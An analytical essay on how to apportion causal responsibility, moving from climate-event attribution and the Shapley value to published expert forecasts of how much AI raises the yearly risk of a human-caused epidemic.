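In July 2010 an area of high pressure settled over western Russia and stayed for weeks. Temperatures rose more than 5°C above normal, and 55,000 people died. Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was "mainly natural in origin". Rahmstorf and Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the heat record would not have occurred without the recent warming, and said their results contradicted those of Dole and colleagues.

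Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed that both approaches could be right. They ran a climate model on volunteers' computers, 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. A heatwave as severe as that of 2010 happened once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs. Its probability had tripled, so two thirds of the risk in the 2000s was due to the change since the 1960s. But the warming had made a once-in-33-years heatwave only about 1°C hotter, less than a fifth of the 2010 temperature anomaly.

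Dole and colleagues had asked about the size of the heatwave, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked about its probability. Their answers differ so much because heatwaves quickly become rarer as they get hotter. A heatwave 4°C above normal is much more common than one 5°C above normal, so adding one degree to every heatwave greatly increases the number that pass 5°C.

Otto and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are only illustrative. The model ran too hot, so they subtracted 3°C from its temperatures, and the result depends on that correction. They also compared two decades rather than worlds with and without human influence, so their two thirds is the share due to warming since the 1960s, whatever its cause.

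Otto and colleagues also thought that Rahmstorf and Coumou should have written that warming had made the event five times as likely, or that 80% of the current risk was due to warming, instead of giving a probability that the record would not have occurred without warming. Three years later Hannart and colleagues, including Otto, set out the assumptions under which Rahmstorf and Coumou's wording is correct.

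The Russian heatwave had a second cause, very dry soil, which heats the air above it because there is little water to evaporate. Climate Change Post, a website that summarises climate research, reports Hauser and colleagues' estimates of how each cause changed the risk. In this table, the risk with neither cause is 1.

| | Ordinary soil | Very dry soil |
|---|---|---|
| Climate of 1960 | 1 | 6 |
| Climate of 2000 | 3 | 13 |

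This is a real counterpart to the four-world table. Without the warming, the risk would fall from 13 to 6, so 54% of it depends on the warming. Without the dry soil, it would fall to 3, so 77% depends on the soil, and these shares add up to 131%. The two causes interact on both the additive and multiplicative scales, since adding their separate effects predicts a risk of 8 and multiplying them predicts 18, instead of 13. Warming triples the risk when the soil is ordinary, adding 2, and roughly doubles it when the soil is dry, adding 7. Even with good models, scientists need to specify the state of the soil before they can say how much the warming mattered.

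### Holding the weather fixed

Climate models consistently show that a warmer atmosphere produces more heat and holds more moisture, but their results differ on how warming changes the movements of the air, such as the high pressure that settled over Russia. If the models are wrong about those movements, their estimates of how often a heatwave occurs may also be wrong.

The storyline approach avoids this problem by taking the weather pattern as given. Scientists simulate the same pattern in today's climate and in a cooler one, and report how much more severe warming made the event. Tandon describes one such study, which concluded that the heatwaves of 2003 and 2010 would have been 2.5–4°C cooler without climate change. That is well above the 1°C that Otto and colleagues found for Russia, probably in part because they compared the 2000s with the 1960s, when the climate had already warmed somewhat.

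The approach is especially useful for unprecedented events. In 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific north-west of North America broke some local records by more than 6°C. According to the climate scientist Nicholas Leach, statistical models often imply that such events are impossible. Both p0 and p1 are then zero, so the fraction is undefined.

Leach and his colleagues studied the 2021 heatwave by running weather forecasts from different starting dates. A forecast that began three days before the peak closely reproduced the actual weather, so most of the weather was fixed. One that began two to four months earlier let the weather develop in many ways, as in the older method. The team estimated that climate change had made the heatwave 1.3°C hotter and eight times as likely. World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes rapid studies, had estimated at least 150 times as likely. The difference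 looks small when expressed as the fraction of the risk attributable to climate change (87.5% and more than 99%), because that fraction can never exceed 100%.

Critics objected that storylines could overstate human influence, since warming may also make the weather pattern itself less likely. García-Portela and Maraun's *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change* discusses the example of the heavy rain that flooded parts of Germany in 2013. Because warmer air holds more water, warming alone should have turned a once-in-200-years rainfall into a once-in-120-years one, an attributable fraction of 40%. But simulations that also included changes in the movement of the air showed no change in the probability, apparently because the two effects cancelled out.

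García-Portela and Maraun reply that changes in air movement can also make an event worse, in which case a storyline understates human influence. They add that the older method has a similar weakness, because a team that uses only a few models may happen to choose ones that all err in the same direction. So storylines don't always overstate human influence, but the German floods still show that they can leave out something important.

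Lloyd and Shepherd (2021), in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts*, think that storylines suit courts because courts deal with particular injuries. In one case they discuss, young Americans sued their government over climate change. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth testified that warming had worsened thawing ground and wildfires around one plaintiff's home in Alaska. The government's expert objected that Trenberth had not examined other local factors. Lloyd and Shepherd answer that such factors are part of how the harm came about and don't compete with warming as an explanation, just as frost damage to a road depends on there being a road. The court dismissed the case for other reasons, without settling the question.

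### Multiplying damages by the fraction

Scientists can multiply the fraction by an event's total damage to estimate how much of it climate change caused, but another method can give a very different answer. Some researchers estimated that Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017, caused $90 billion of damage and that the fraction for its rainfall was about three quarters, so they attributed $67 billion to climate change. Others compared the actual rainfall with what would have fallen without the warming, and attributed only $13 billion to it. Otto calls the discrepancy considerable and thinks researchers need to understand it better.

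Multiplying the death toll by the fraction treats a heatwave just below the threshold as harmless. Suppose a heatwave kills 1,000 people, and without the warming the same weather would have produced a slightly cooler heatwave that killed 800. If the fraction is 75%, multiplying gives 750 deaths due to the warming, while comparing the two heatwaves gives 200. Researchers who used multiplication for the Russian heatwave of 2010 attributed almost 45,000 of the 55,000 deaths to climate change. But according to figures from Otto and colleagues, a heatwave only about 1°C cooler would have been as common in the 1960s as the 2010 heatwave was in the 2000s.

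Otto thinks multiplication is easy to justify when the damage is all or nothing, as when a dam breaks. Some of the researchers who had calculated the $67 billion later warned that the fraction describes a class of events and is generally unsuitable for estimating how much warming contributed to a specific impact. Where scientists know how deaths rise with temperature, they can estimate the effect directly. Researchers who did this for London in 2003 attributed 64 of an estimated 315 deaths to climate change, or about 20%.

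### Dividing a heatwave among emitters

People who sue a company or a country over climate change need to know how much of the harm that emitter caused, but the studies above treat human influence as a single cause. Lloyd and Shepherd mention a case in which a court doubted that the plaintiffs could connect the rise in greenhouse gases to the defendants' own emissions. Lloyd and Shepherd see no fundamental obstacle to making that connection, because scientists could run a climate model with those specific emissions.

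The scientists would still have to choose whether to add one emitter to a world without human emissions or remove it from the actual world. Hannart and Naveau describe the same choice for gases and other influences on the climate. Studies of long-term warming usually simulate one influence by itself, but Hannart and Naveau argue that the right comparison is a world with every influence except the one in question. The shared set of simulations climate scientists used at the time included no run with everything except carbon dioxide.

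This example reuses the yearly probabilities of 0.08% and 0.8% to show how much the choice matters. It assumes, only for illustration, that each emitter causes an equal part of the warming and that each equal step of warming multiplies the probability of the heatwave by the same factor. The table gives each emitter's share of today's risk.

| Method | Each of 2 emitters | Total | Each of 100 emitters | Total |
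|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one emitter to a world with none | 22% | 43% | 0.23% | 23% |
| Remove one emitter from the actual world | 68% | 137% | 2.3% | 228% |
| Divide the joint effect by emissions | 45% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |

Removing all the emitters would remove 90% of the risk, and only the last method gives shares that add up to 90%. The gap between the other two methods widens as the number of emitters grows. With a hundred emitters, removing one gives a share about ten times as large as adding one.

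Legal tests can also miss small emitters. Some scholars have proposed that courts treat climate change as the cause of an event if the fraction exceeds 50%, meaning that climate change more than doubled the event's probability. García-Portela and Maraun note that a 99% increase would not count. In the example with a hundred emitters, each one raises the probability by about 2%, so none would come near the threshold, although together they make the heatwave ten times as likely. AI companies that release similar models are in much the same position.

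Dividing by emissions is still a convention, but it has a justification that a split between AI and biotechnology lacks. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever company emits it, so emissions can be counted like the bricks laid by Lewontin's two bricklayers. Know-how and laboratory equipment have no common unit, so AI and biotechnology are more like the bricks and the mortar.

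### What carries over to biological risk

The distinction between necessary and sufficient causes also applies to AI's role in epidemics. In the four-world table, the yearly risk is 0.3% without AI and 1.0% with it. The probability that AI was necessary for an epidemic that occurred is 70%, while the probability that it would be sufficient to cause one in a given year is 0.7%. People who hear only the 70% figure may think AI makes an epidemic likely, and people who hear only the 0.7% figure may think AI hardly matters.

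The difference between size and probability also applies to biological risk. AI's share of the risk may depend on the death toll used to define it, just as the fraction attributed to climate change depends on the temperature used to define a heatwave. AI could also raise an epidemic's death toll from two million to five million, which would add three million deaths without changing the probability that the epidemic kills more than one million people.

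Holding the weather fixed is like removing AI but keeping today's biotechnology. The storyline of the German floods left out the effect of warming on how the air moved, just as AI's but-for effect of 0.7 points leaves out any part AI played in advancing biotechnology.

The two assumptions behind the formula for necessity are much less secure for AI. Attackers choose whether to use AI, so it is not external in the way that emissions are in a simulation, and confounding is a problem again. AI may also prevent some epidemics. If it stops a fifth of outbreaks, as in the earlier example about vaccines and detection, only 0.24 of the 0.3 points of risk that would exist without AI remain in the actual world. The other 0.76 points of actual risk come from epidemics that would not have happened without AI, so the probability of necessity is 76%, not 70%.

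Climate scientists also have evidence about what the climate would be like without human influence, and nobody has similar evidence about biological risk without AI. They can check a climate model against temperature records that go back to 1851, and the model is based on the equations of fluid motion. No equations describe how many people will want to cause an epidemic, or how often they will succeed. Even with these advantages, Hannart and colleagues estimate that without human influence a heatwave like the one in 2003 would occur somewhere between once in 350 years and once in 2,500 years. Forecasters' guesses about the risk of an epidemic without AI are likely to vary at least as widely.

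## Does the Shapley value give a fair split?

The Shapley value can divide a risk even between causes that have no common unit, such as know-how and laboratory equipment. It uses only how much the risk changes when each cause is added, and its shares always add up to the total increase in risk. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to work out what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player when players gain by cooperating.

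### Averaging over the two orders

If the AI advance and the biotechnology advance arrive one at a time, the risk each one adds in the four-world table depends on which comes first. All figures are percentage points of yearly risk.

| Order of arrival | AI adds | Biotechnology adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then biotechnology | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Biotechnology, then AI | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
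| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The bottom row gives the Shapley values. With the earlier symbols for the four risks, AI's value is

½ [(p10 − p00) + (p11 − p01)]

which is the average of its first-in and last-in effects. With three causes there are six possible orders, and each cause gets the average of what it adds in all six.

AI's 0.4 points are 44% of the rise in risk but 40% of today's risk, because 0.1 points of today's risk existed before either advance. The 0.4 is also what AI would add on average if a coin toss decided whether AI or the biotechnology arrived first.

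### The axioms

The case for the Shapley value rests on conditions (axioms) that a rule for sharing ought to meet. Textbooks usually list four of them. Restated for causes, they are:

- The shares add up to the whole rise (efficiency).
- Two causes that make the same difference in every combination get the same share (symmetry).
- A cause that never makes any difference gets nothing (the null-player axiom).
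- If the risk is the sum of two separate risks, such as attacks and accidents, a cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each (additivity).

The four-world table shows why only one rule meets all four conditions. Additivity lets us divide each of the three parts of the rise separately and add up the results. Biotechnology makes no difference to the 0.1 points from AI alone, so AI gets all of that part. For the same reason, biotechnology gets all of its own 0.2 points. The two causes are interchangeable in the interaction of 0.6 points, so each gets 0.3. The totals are 0.4 points for AI and 0.5 for biotechnology.

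Dropping any axiom makes other rules possible. An equal split would give each cause 0.45 and satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but it would also give half of the rise to a cause that had done nothing. Additivity is probably the least intuitive of the four axioms, and game theorists later found that they didn't need it. If a cause's share can depend only on what that cause adds in each combination, efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the Shapley value.

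The axioms thus set λ, the fraction of the interaction that goes to AI, at one half. Anyone who rejects this split has to reject an axiom, so the question is whether axioms written for players in a game also suit causes of risk.

Players who bargain have something to divide, and any of them can walk away. If a $900 deal needs both partners, either can block it by refusing, so $450 each is a reasonable guess at what they will agree to. AI and biotechnology can't refuse anything, and there is no money to divide. Without it, there is less reason to require that the shares add up to the total (the efficiency condition), and attributable fractions don't have to meet that condition.

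Symmetry, which rules out favouritism among players, also means something different when applied to causes. It implies that if swapping AI and biotechnology would leave the four risks unchanged, no other information about the two technologies should affect their shares. But people who ask about AI's share often have other information in mind, such as which technology is easier to control or whose makers should have known better.

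The null-player axiom carries over well. So does additivity if we measure risk as the expected number of epidemics, because the expected numbers from attacks and from accidents add up to the total.

### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists adopted the idea so that the fractions for separate risk factors would not add up to more than the joint fraction. Cox (1985), in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, drew on game theory to divide a risk among interacting causes, and defended his rule as the only one that satisfies three axioms of risk accounting.

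Ten years later Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller approached the problem through prevention. When a health service removes several risk factors one after another, the benefit of each step depends on the steps before it. A factor's sequential attributable fraction is the additional share of the original cases prevented by removing it after certain others. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, gives an example from an Italian study of breast cancer. Raising everyone's intake of beta-carotene to a certain level might have avoided 15.0% of cases, and raising vitamin E as well would have brought the total to 21.5%. Vitamin E's sequential fraction after beta-carotene is therefore 6.5%. Starting with vitamin E would probably have given different figures for both vitamins.

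Eide and Gefeller removed the dependence on order by averaging the sequential fractions over every possible order. They called the result the average attributable fraction. In the four-world table, removing AI first eliminates 70% of today's risk and removing it after biotechnology eliminates 10%, so its average is 40%. Removing biotechnology first eliminates 80% and removing it after AI eliminates 20%, so its average is 50%. The averages add up to the joint attributable fraction, 90%, and each equals that technology's Shapley value divided by today's risk.

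Land and Gefeller made the link to game theory explicit in 1997. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, credit them with showing that no other allocation method satisfies several desirable conditions of rationality. Ferguson and colleagues also apply the method to a survey of chronic cough among 4,270 residents of Hordaland county, Norway.

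| Risk factor | Average attributable fraction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 35.0% | 25.3% to 44.6% |
| Urban or rural residence | 12.7% | 4.8% to 20.7% |
| Gas or dust at work | 12.5% | 7.2% to 17.8% |
| All three | 60.2% | 49.6% to 70.7% |

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that smoking should be the priority. They are probably right, since its fraction is almost three times as large as either of the others. But 35% is an average over all the orders, and ending smoking while the other factors stayed the same would probably prevent more than that. The confidence intervals account for chance in who took part in the survey, but not for the choice of rule.

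According to Columbia Public Health, there is no statistical test or other empirical method for deciding between average and sequential fractions, though Ruckinger and colleagues compared the two and found average fractions more plausible.

A rival method weights causes proportionally instead of equally. *The Attributable Risk in a Multifactorial Situation* (published online in 2018) compares it with the Shapley value in an invented example with three exposures. The two methods gave the exposures different shares and ranked them differently. According to the article, the results differ partly because of the weights and partly because the rival method leaves out some of the interaction between exposures.

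Adding a third cause to the four-world table shows how a ranking can change. Suppose a growing number of careless laboratories adds 0.3 points whatever happens to AI and biotechnology, so the total rise is 1.2 points. A proportional rule would divide the 1.2 points according to how much each cause adds alone.

| Cause | Effect alone | Shapley value | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless laboratories | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
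| Biotechnology | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The laboratories rank last under the Shapley value but first under the proportional rule, which gives them 0.3 points of an interaction they play no part in. The article recommends staying with the Shapley value until researchers understand the alternative better, which seems sensible. This simple proportional rule also cannot divide the risk when no cause has any effect alone, because there are no proportions to use.

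### Half each, whatever the science

If neither advance raises the risk without the other, the Shapley value always gives 50% to each. In one world, attackers might need ten minutes of a chatbot's help and three years of work with new equipment. In another, they might need three years of the chatbot's help and ten minutes with the equipment. If the four yearly risks are the same in both worlds, AI's share is 50% in both. Learning exactly what AI contributes to an attack would not change that share unless it changed one of the four risks.

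The Shapley split does depend on the evidence when each cause also has an effect on its own. In the four-world table, biotechnology gets 0.1 points more than AI because its separate effect is 0.1 points larger. But the larger the share of the risk that comes from people who need both advances, the closer the split gets to 50/50.

### How many causes are there?

The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the causes. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay in favour of the method, gives an invented example. An Indian state with 10 million inhabitants vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity that sends reminders raises this to 35%, another 500,000 people. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for half of the increase, or 250,000 people. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for an eleventh, or about 45,000.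 The charity's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although its reminders are the same.

Similarly, someone could count cheaper DNA and cheaper equipment as two advances in biotechnology, or chatbots and design tools as two advances in AI. The table below gives AI's share of the rise, first if both technologies are strictly necessary and then using the figures from the four-world table.

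| How one counts the causes | Strict joint necessity | Four-world table |
|---|---|---|
| One AI cause and one biotechnology cause | 50% | 44% |
| Biotechnology as two parts, both necessary | 33% | 33% |
| AI as two parts, both necessary | 67% | 56% |
| AI as two interchangeable models | 33% | 33% |

In the last row either model is enough, as when two companies release equally capable chatbots. Sempere has an equivalent case, in which an organisation has one post to fill and two suitable applicants. The organisation gets two thirds of the value of the work and each applicant gets a sixth, because either applicant could replace the other. Biotechnology is in the organisation's position, so with seven interchangeable models it would get seven eighths. (Sempere's figure for seven applicants is 85.7%, but the pattern of the other examples gives 87.5%.) AI's total share would fall from a half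 with one model to an eighth with seven, because more companies were selling the same dangerous help.

It is unsettled whether AI should count as one cause or two. AI agents are systems built on general models that can plan, use other software and carry out long tasks by themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a preliminary brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that agents combined with biological tools, such as design tools, may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. An agent could help novices use tools that normally require an expert, and could help experts do things that neither they nor the tools could manage before.

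On that account, AI is at least two interacting causes. But the Forum expects agents to become able to reproduce some of what restricted tools do, which would make agents and tools partial substitutes. It also counts components of automated laboratory work as biological tools, though one could reasonably class them as biotechnology. The brief gives no probabilities, so it can't show how much of the risk depends on the combination.

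Suppose an attack required an AI agent, a biological tool and modern laboratory equipment. Each would get a Shapley share of one third. AI's share would be two thirds if the tool counted as AI, one third if it counted as biotechnology, and one half if the agent and the tool counted as a single cause. People who agreed on every fact about the attack could still give any of these three answers.

The method also allows causes other than technologies. If all the risk in the four-world table came from deliberate attacks, it would be zero without the attackers' intention. Then 0.1 points of today's risk would depend only on the intention, 0.1 on the intention and AI, 0.2 on the intention and biotechnology, and 0.6 on all three. If we divide each piece equally among the causes it depends on, the intention gets 0.45 points, biotechnology 0.30 and AI 0.25, so AI's share of today's risk falls from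 40% to 25%. If we also count a health system that fails to contain the epidemic as a necessary cause, AI's share falls to 18%.

### Points or logarithms

The Shapley value averages differences in risk, so the split depends on the scale used to measure them. On a logarithmic scale, adding AI first contributes log 2 (the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2%), and adding it last contributes log 3.33 (from 0.3% to 1.0%). The average of the two is 41% of log 10, the total rise, so AI's share is 41%, compared with 44% when the differences are measured in percentage points. Equivalently, AI multiplies the risk by about 2.6 and biotechnology by about 3.9, and together they multiply it by 10.

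A gap of three percentage points hardly matters, but the gap can be much wider. If the risk were 0.01% with neither advance, 0.1% with AI only, 0.9% with biotechnology only and 1.0% with both, AI's share would be 10% measured in percentage points and 26% on a logarithmic scale. But with two causes, the one with the larger effect alone gets the larger share on either scale.

Logarithms also fail when a risk is zero, because zero has no logarithm. So they can't be used in the example with the attacker's intention, or in any case where there was no risk before the two advances.

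Researchers can also use other scales. *A General Framework for and New Normalization of Attributable Proportion* (Hössjer, Kockum and colleagues, 2016) lists several models of what it means for causes not to interact. One of them, the disjunctive model, uses the logarithm of the probability that the harm does not happen. For small yearly risks, it gives practically the same split as percentage points. Measured in percentage points, AI's share of the rise in the chance of at least one epidemic is 44% over a year but 38% over 500 years. On the disjunctive scale, it is 44% over any period. This is a good reason to prefer the disjunctive scale for long forecasts, though researchers don't have to use it.

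### Sempere's argument and the replies

Sempere wants the Shapley value to replace the but-for effect, which he calls counterfactual impact, when several people act together. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and yields 15 units of good, while two separate projects need one donation each and yield 10 apiece. If the donors support the joint project, each has a but-for effect of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project. So both choose the joint project, and together they produce 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value would credit each donor with only 7.5 for the joint project, so both would choose the separate ones.

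Another of his examples resembles the problem of AI companies with similar models. Ten people each copy and release a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's but-for effect is zero because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns 1 million units of damage to each. The NESS test would also count all ten as causes, but unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't give amounts that add up to the damage.

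Critics replied that the Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of any action a person can take. In the example of the two donors, suppose the other donor has already given $1,000 to the joint project. You can now add 15 units by joining or 10 by going elsewhere, but if you choose by Shapley value you would go elsewhere, because your credit for joining is only 7.5. Parfit made the same objection to equal shares with his trapped miners. Defenders answered that a donation already made is no longer a move in the game, which leaves one player, and Sempere points out that with a single player the Shapley value and the but-for effect are the same. This answer works, but it removes much of the Shapley value's claimed advantage over the but-for test. Its users now have to judge whose decisions are still open, just as users of the but-for test have to predict what others will do.

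In another case the critics discussed, three teams could each try to develop the same vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 units and has an independent 50% chance of success, and success is worth 8 units however many teams achieve it. One attempt has an expected net value of 2, and so do two attempts, but three have a value of only 1. Each team's Shapley value is a third of a unit, so if teams went ahead whenever their value was positive, all three would. The third attempt would cost more than the expected value it added. Teams that talked to each other could agree that only one or two of them would try.

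The other side has a point about large funders, who rarely face fixed decisions because other donors watch what they do and adjust. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that the way effective altruists use counterfactual reasoning has biased their funding against cooperation. Whichever side is right about donors, the argument concerns people who can change their plans in response to each other. That may include AI companies deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't include AI and biotechnology themselves, which make no decisions. Sempere's best reason for the Shapley value therefore doesn't apply to splitting risk between them.

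The Shapley value can also give credit to things that played no part in what happened. In Sempere's essay, one charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets, and a government department that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them spends nothing. The department still gets $250,000 of the credit. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that helped an attacker and an unopened textbook that could have replaced it would each get half the credit.

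The replies also objected that someone has to estimate the risk for every combination of causes. Two causes require four estimates, three require eight and ten require 1,024. The calculation itself is manageable. Ferguson and colleagues simulated a disease with 25 genetic causes, which have more than 33 million combinations. An exact answer would have taken a desktop computer over three years, but averaging over 1,000 random orders of adding the causes took about two minutes and was generally accurate to within 0.1 percentage points. They could do this because they had thousands of simulated patients to fit a statistical model to. There are no comparable data for epidemics, so someone would have to guess the risk for each combination.

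With only two causes, the extra guesswork is modest, because the Shapley value needs only one figure that the but-for effect does not, AI's first-in effect. If forecasters agreed that the but-for effect was 0.7 points but put the first-in effect anywhere from 0 to 0.2 points, AI's Shapley value would range only from 0.35 to 0.45 points.

### Groups and weights

The usual remedy for the regrouping problem is to fix the groups in advance. The Owen value first splits the total among the groups, treating each as a single player, and then divides each group's share among its members. Under strict joint necessity, AI would keep its 50% however many parts biotechnology had, and if biotechnology had two necessary parts, each would get 25%. In epidemiology, *Partitioning methods for multifactorial risk attribution* (Land, Vogel and Gefeller, 2001) covers exposures that fall into ranked classes or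 into groups of equal rank.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the groups. In the example with the agent, the tool and the equipment, the agent gets 25% if the tool is grouped with it and 50% if the tool is grouped with the equipment. AI as a whole gets half in both cases, if AI means everything in the group labelled AI and nothing else. But it gets half only because there are two groups, and adding a third for the attacker's intention would reduce its share to a third.

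Ferguson and colleagues suggest another change, which is to give more weight to the orders in which people are likely to remove the causes. Some risk factors are easier to tackle than others, and if only one order were possible, the sequential fractions for that order would be correct. Let w be the probability that society brings AI under control before biotechnology. AI's part of the rise is then 0.1 + 0.6w. With w at 80%, AI gets 0.58 points and biotechnology 0.32.

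This is the old formula with w in place of λ, but w at least refers to something in the world, so people can argue about it with evidence. But AI's share now depends on a forecast of policy, and the reasoning can become circular. If a government tackled AI first because AI had the larger share, w would rise, and AI's share would rise with it.

A third possibility is to weight the causes themselves. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and the Shapley value gives them equal shares, although most people would say that the match caused the fire, probably because oxygen is always there and struck matches are rare. Rarer causes could therefore get a larger part of the interaction. If AI had twice the weight of biotechnology, for example, it would get 0.4 of the 0.6 points and 0.5 points in total. But a weight based on rarity would shrink as more people used AI, so AI's share would fall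 even if it remained just as necessary to the attacks that depend on it.

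## What shares do published forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk imply?

Without data on human-caused epidemics, researchers have asked people to estimate the risks. Two studies from 2025 give the yearly risk with and without certain AI abilities, which implies that AI's share is between 76% and 85%. That is much higher than the best trial of AI help in a real laboratory would suggest. These are but-for shares, and neither study gives the risk without recent biotechnology, so they can't be used to split the risk between AI and biotechnology.

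### The forecasts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments, and 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts complete a specified laboratory task.

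The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports what the experts forecast if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Governments of major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the experts' median forecast of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

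Righetti's (2025) model for GovAI, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only individuals or very small groups who deliberately cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies five estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what fraction could do the technical work, what fraction would avoid being stopped, what fraction would try in a given year, and how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic. A sixth estimate, the number of deaths, turns the probability into expected deaths. If any of the first five estimates is zero, the risk is zero.

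Righetti estimated that substantial AI help with both the technical work and the planning would raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his report gave median estimates of 0.1% without that help and 0.6% with it. The table shows the shares that each pair of risks implies.

| Forecast | Risk without the AI ability | Risk with it | AI's attributable fraction | Probability of sufficiency |
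|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Experts, laboratory task | 0.3% | 1.25% | 76% | 1.0% |
| Righetti, lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% | 0.9% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% | 0.5% |

If AI never prevents an epidemic and nothing else affects both AI and the epidemic, the attributable fraction is also the probability of necessity, meaning the chance that an epidemic that happened needed the AI ability. In the first row, that chance is 80%. The chance that the ability would cause an epidemic in a year that would otherwise have had none is only 1.2%.

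AI's share also changes when it is measured in deaths instead of the probability of an epidemic. Righetti's reviewers put expected deaths at 2,000 a year without the AI help and 8,000 with it, so AI accounts for 75% of the deaths but 83% of the epidemics.

### Ratios of medians

The 0.3% and the 1.5% are medians of answers to two separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. The two figures therefore don't show that the typical expert attributes 80% of the risk to AI. An example with three invented experts shows how much the share implied by the medians can differ from the typical expert's share.

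| | Without the AI ability | With it | AI's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.05% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 25% |
| Expert C | 2.0% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 25% |

The medians of the first two columns match the real survey, and dividing them gives 80%. But the median of the individual fractions is 25%, and none of the three experts believes anything close to 80%. To find the typical expert's estimate of AI's share, researchers would need to calculate each expert's fraction before taking the median.

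Righetti's 90% range for the risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. AI's share is less uncertain than these overlapping ranges suggest, because much of the uncertainty is common to both estimates. For example, Righetti thinks that between 10% and 40% of attacks would grow into an epidemic, but whatever the true figure is, it multiplies both risks and cancels when one is divided by the other. In a model like this, only the stages that AI changes affect the share, so it can be better known than the risk itself.

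Some of those stages are very hard to observe. In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people who could do the work about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and he assumes they are less likely to try. He also assumes that AI would double the rate at which they try. He considers the rate of attempts the hardest part of the model to estimate, since the public record probably leaves out many foiled or abandoned plots.

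### Supposing that AI has an ability

The experts' 1.5% is an estimate of the risk if AI does this well on the test, which differs slightly from the risk that this ability would add. Someone who supposes that a model passes the test in early 2026 will also conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected. By 2028, AI would then probably be better at many other things too, and might have helped biotechnology advance further. Because the 1.5% includes all of these effects, it is a reasonable estimate for a world in which AI is that far along, but too high for the effect of this ability alone.

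The 0.3% also differs from a risk without AI because it is the experts' unconditional forecast for 2028, which already allows for some chance that AI would have the ability by then. An expert who put that chance at 10% would, to be consistent, have to put the risk without the ability at about 0.17%, because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% is 0.3%. Her attributable fraction for AI would then be 89% instead of 80%. The correction is small for experts who considered the ability unlikely, as most did.

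Righetti's 85% leaves out states and accidents, for which AI may matter less. If those sources added 0.5% a year (an invented figure) that AI did not change, AI would raise the total risk from 0.65% to 1.5% a year, and its share of the total would be 57%. The survey is the better source for biological risk as a whole because its definition includes every human cause.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used some of its answers to choose the figures in his model. His reviewers gave their estimates while reviewing a report that contained his, which may have pulled theirs towards it.

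The experts who took part may also be unrepresentative. According to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts and 46 (3%) completed the survey. The researchers had told people to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Experts who think the subject is overblown were probably the least willing to spend that long on it, which would make the estimates of both the risk and AI's share too high. However, the generalists gave similar answers, and the researchers had invited them for their forecasting records rather than their interest in biology. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation for the result but doesn't rule it out.

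### A condition that AI had already met

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virology team until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested some models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only part of the same test. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI had probably met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

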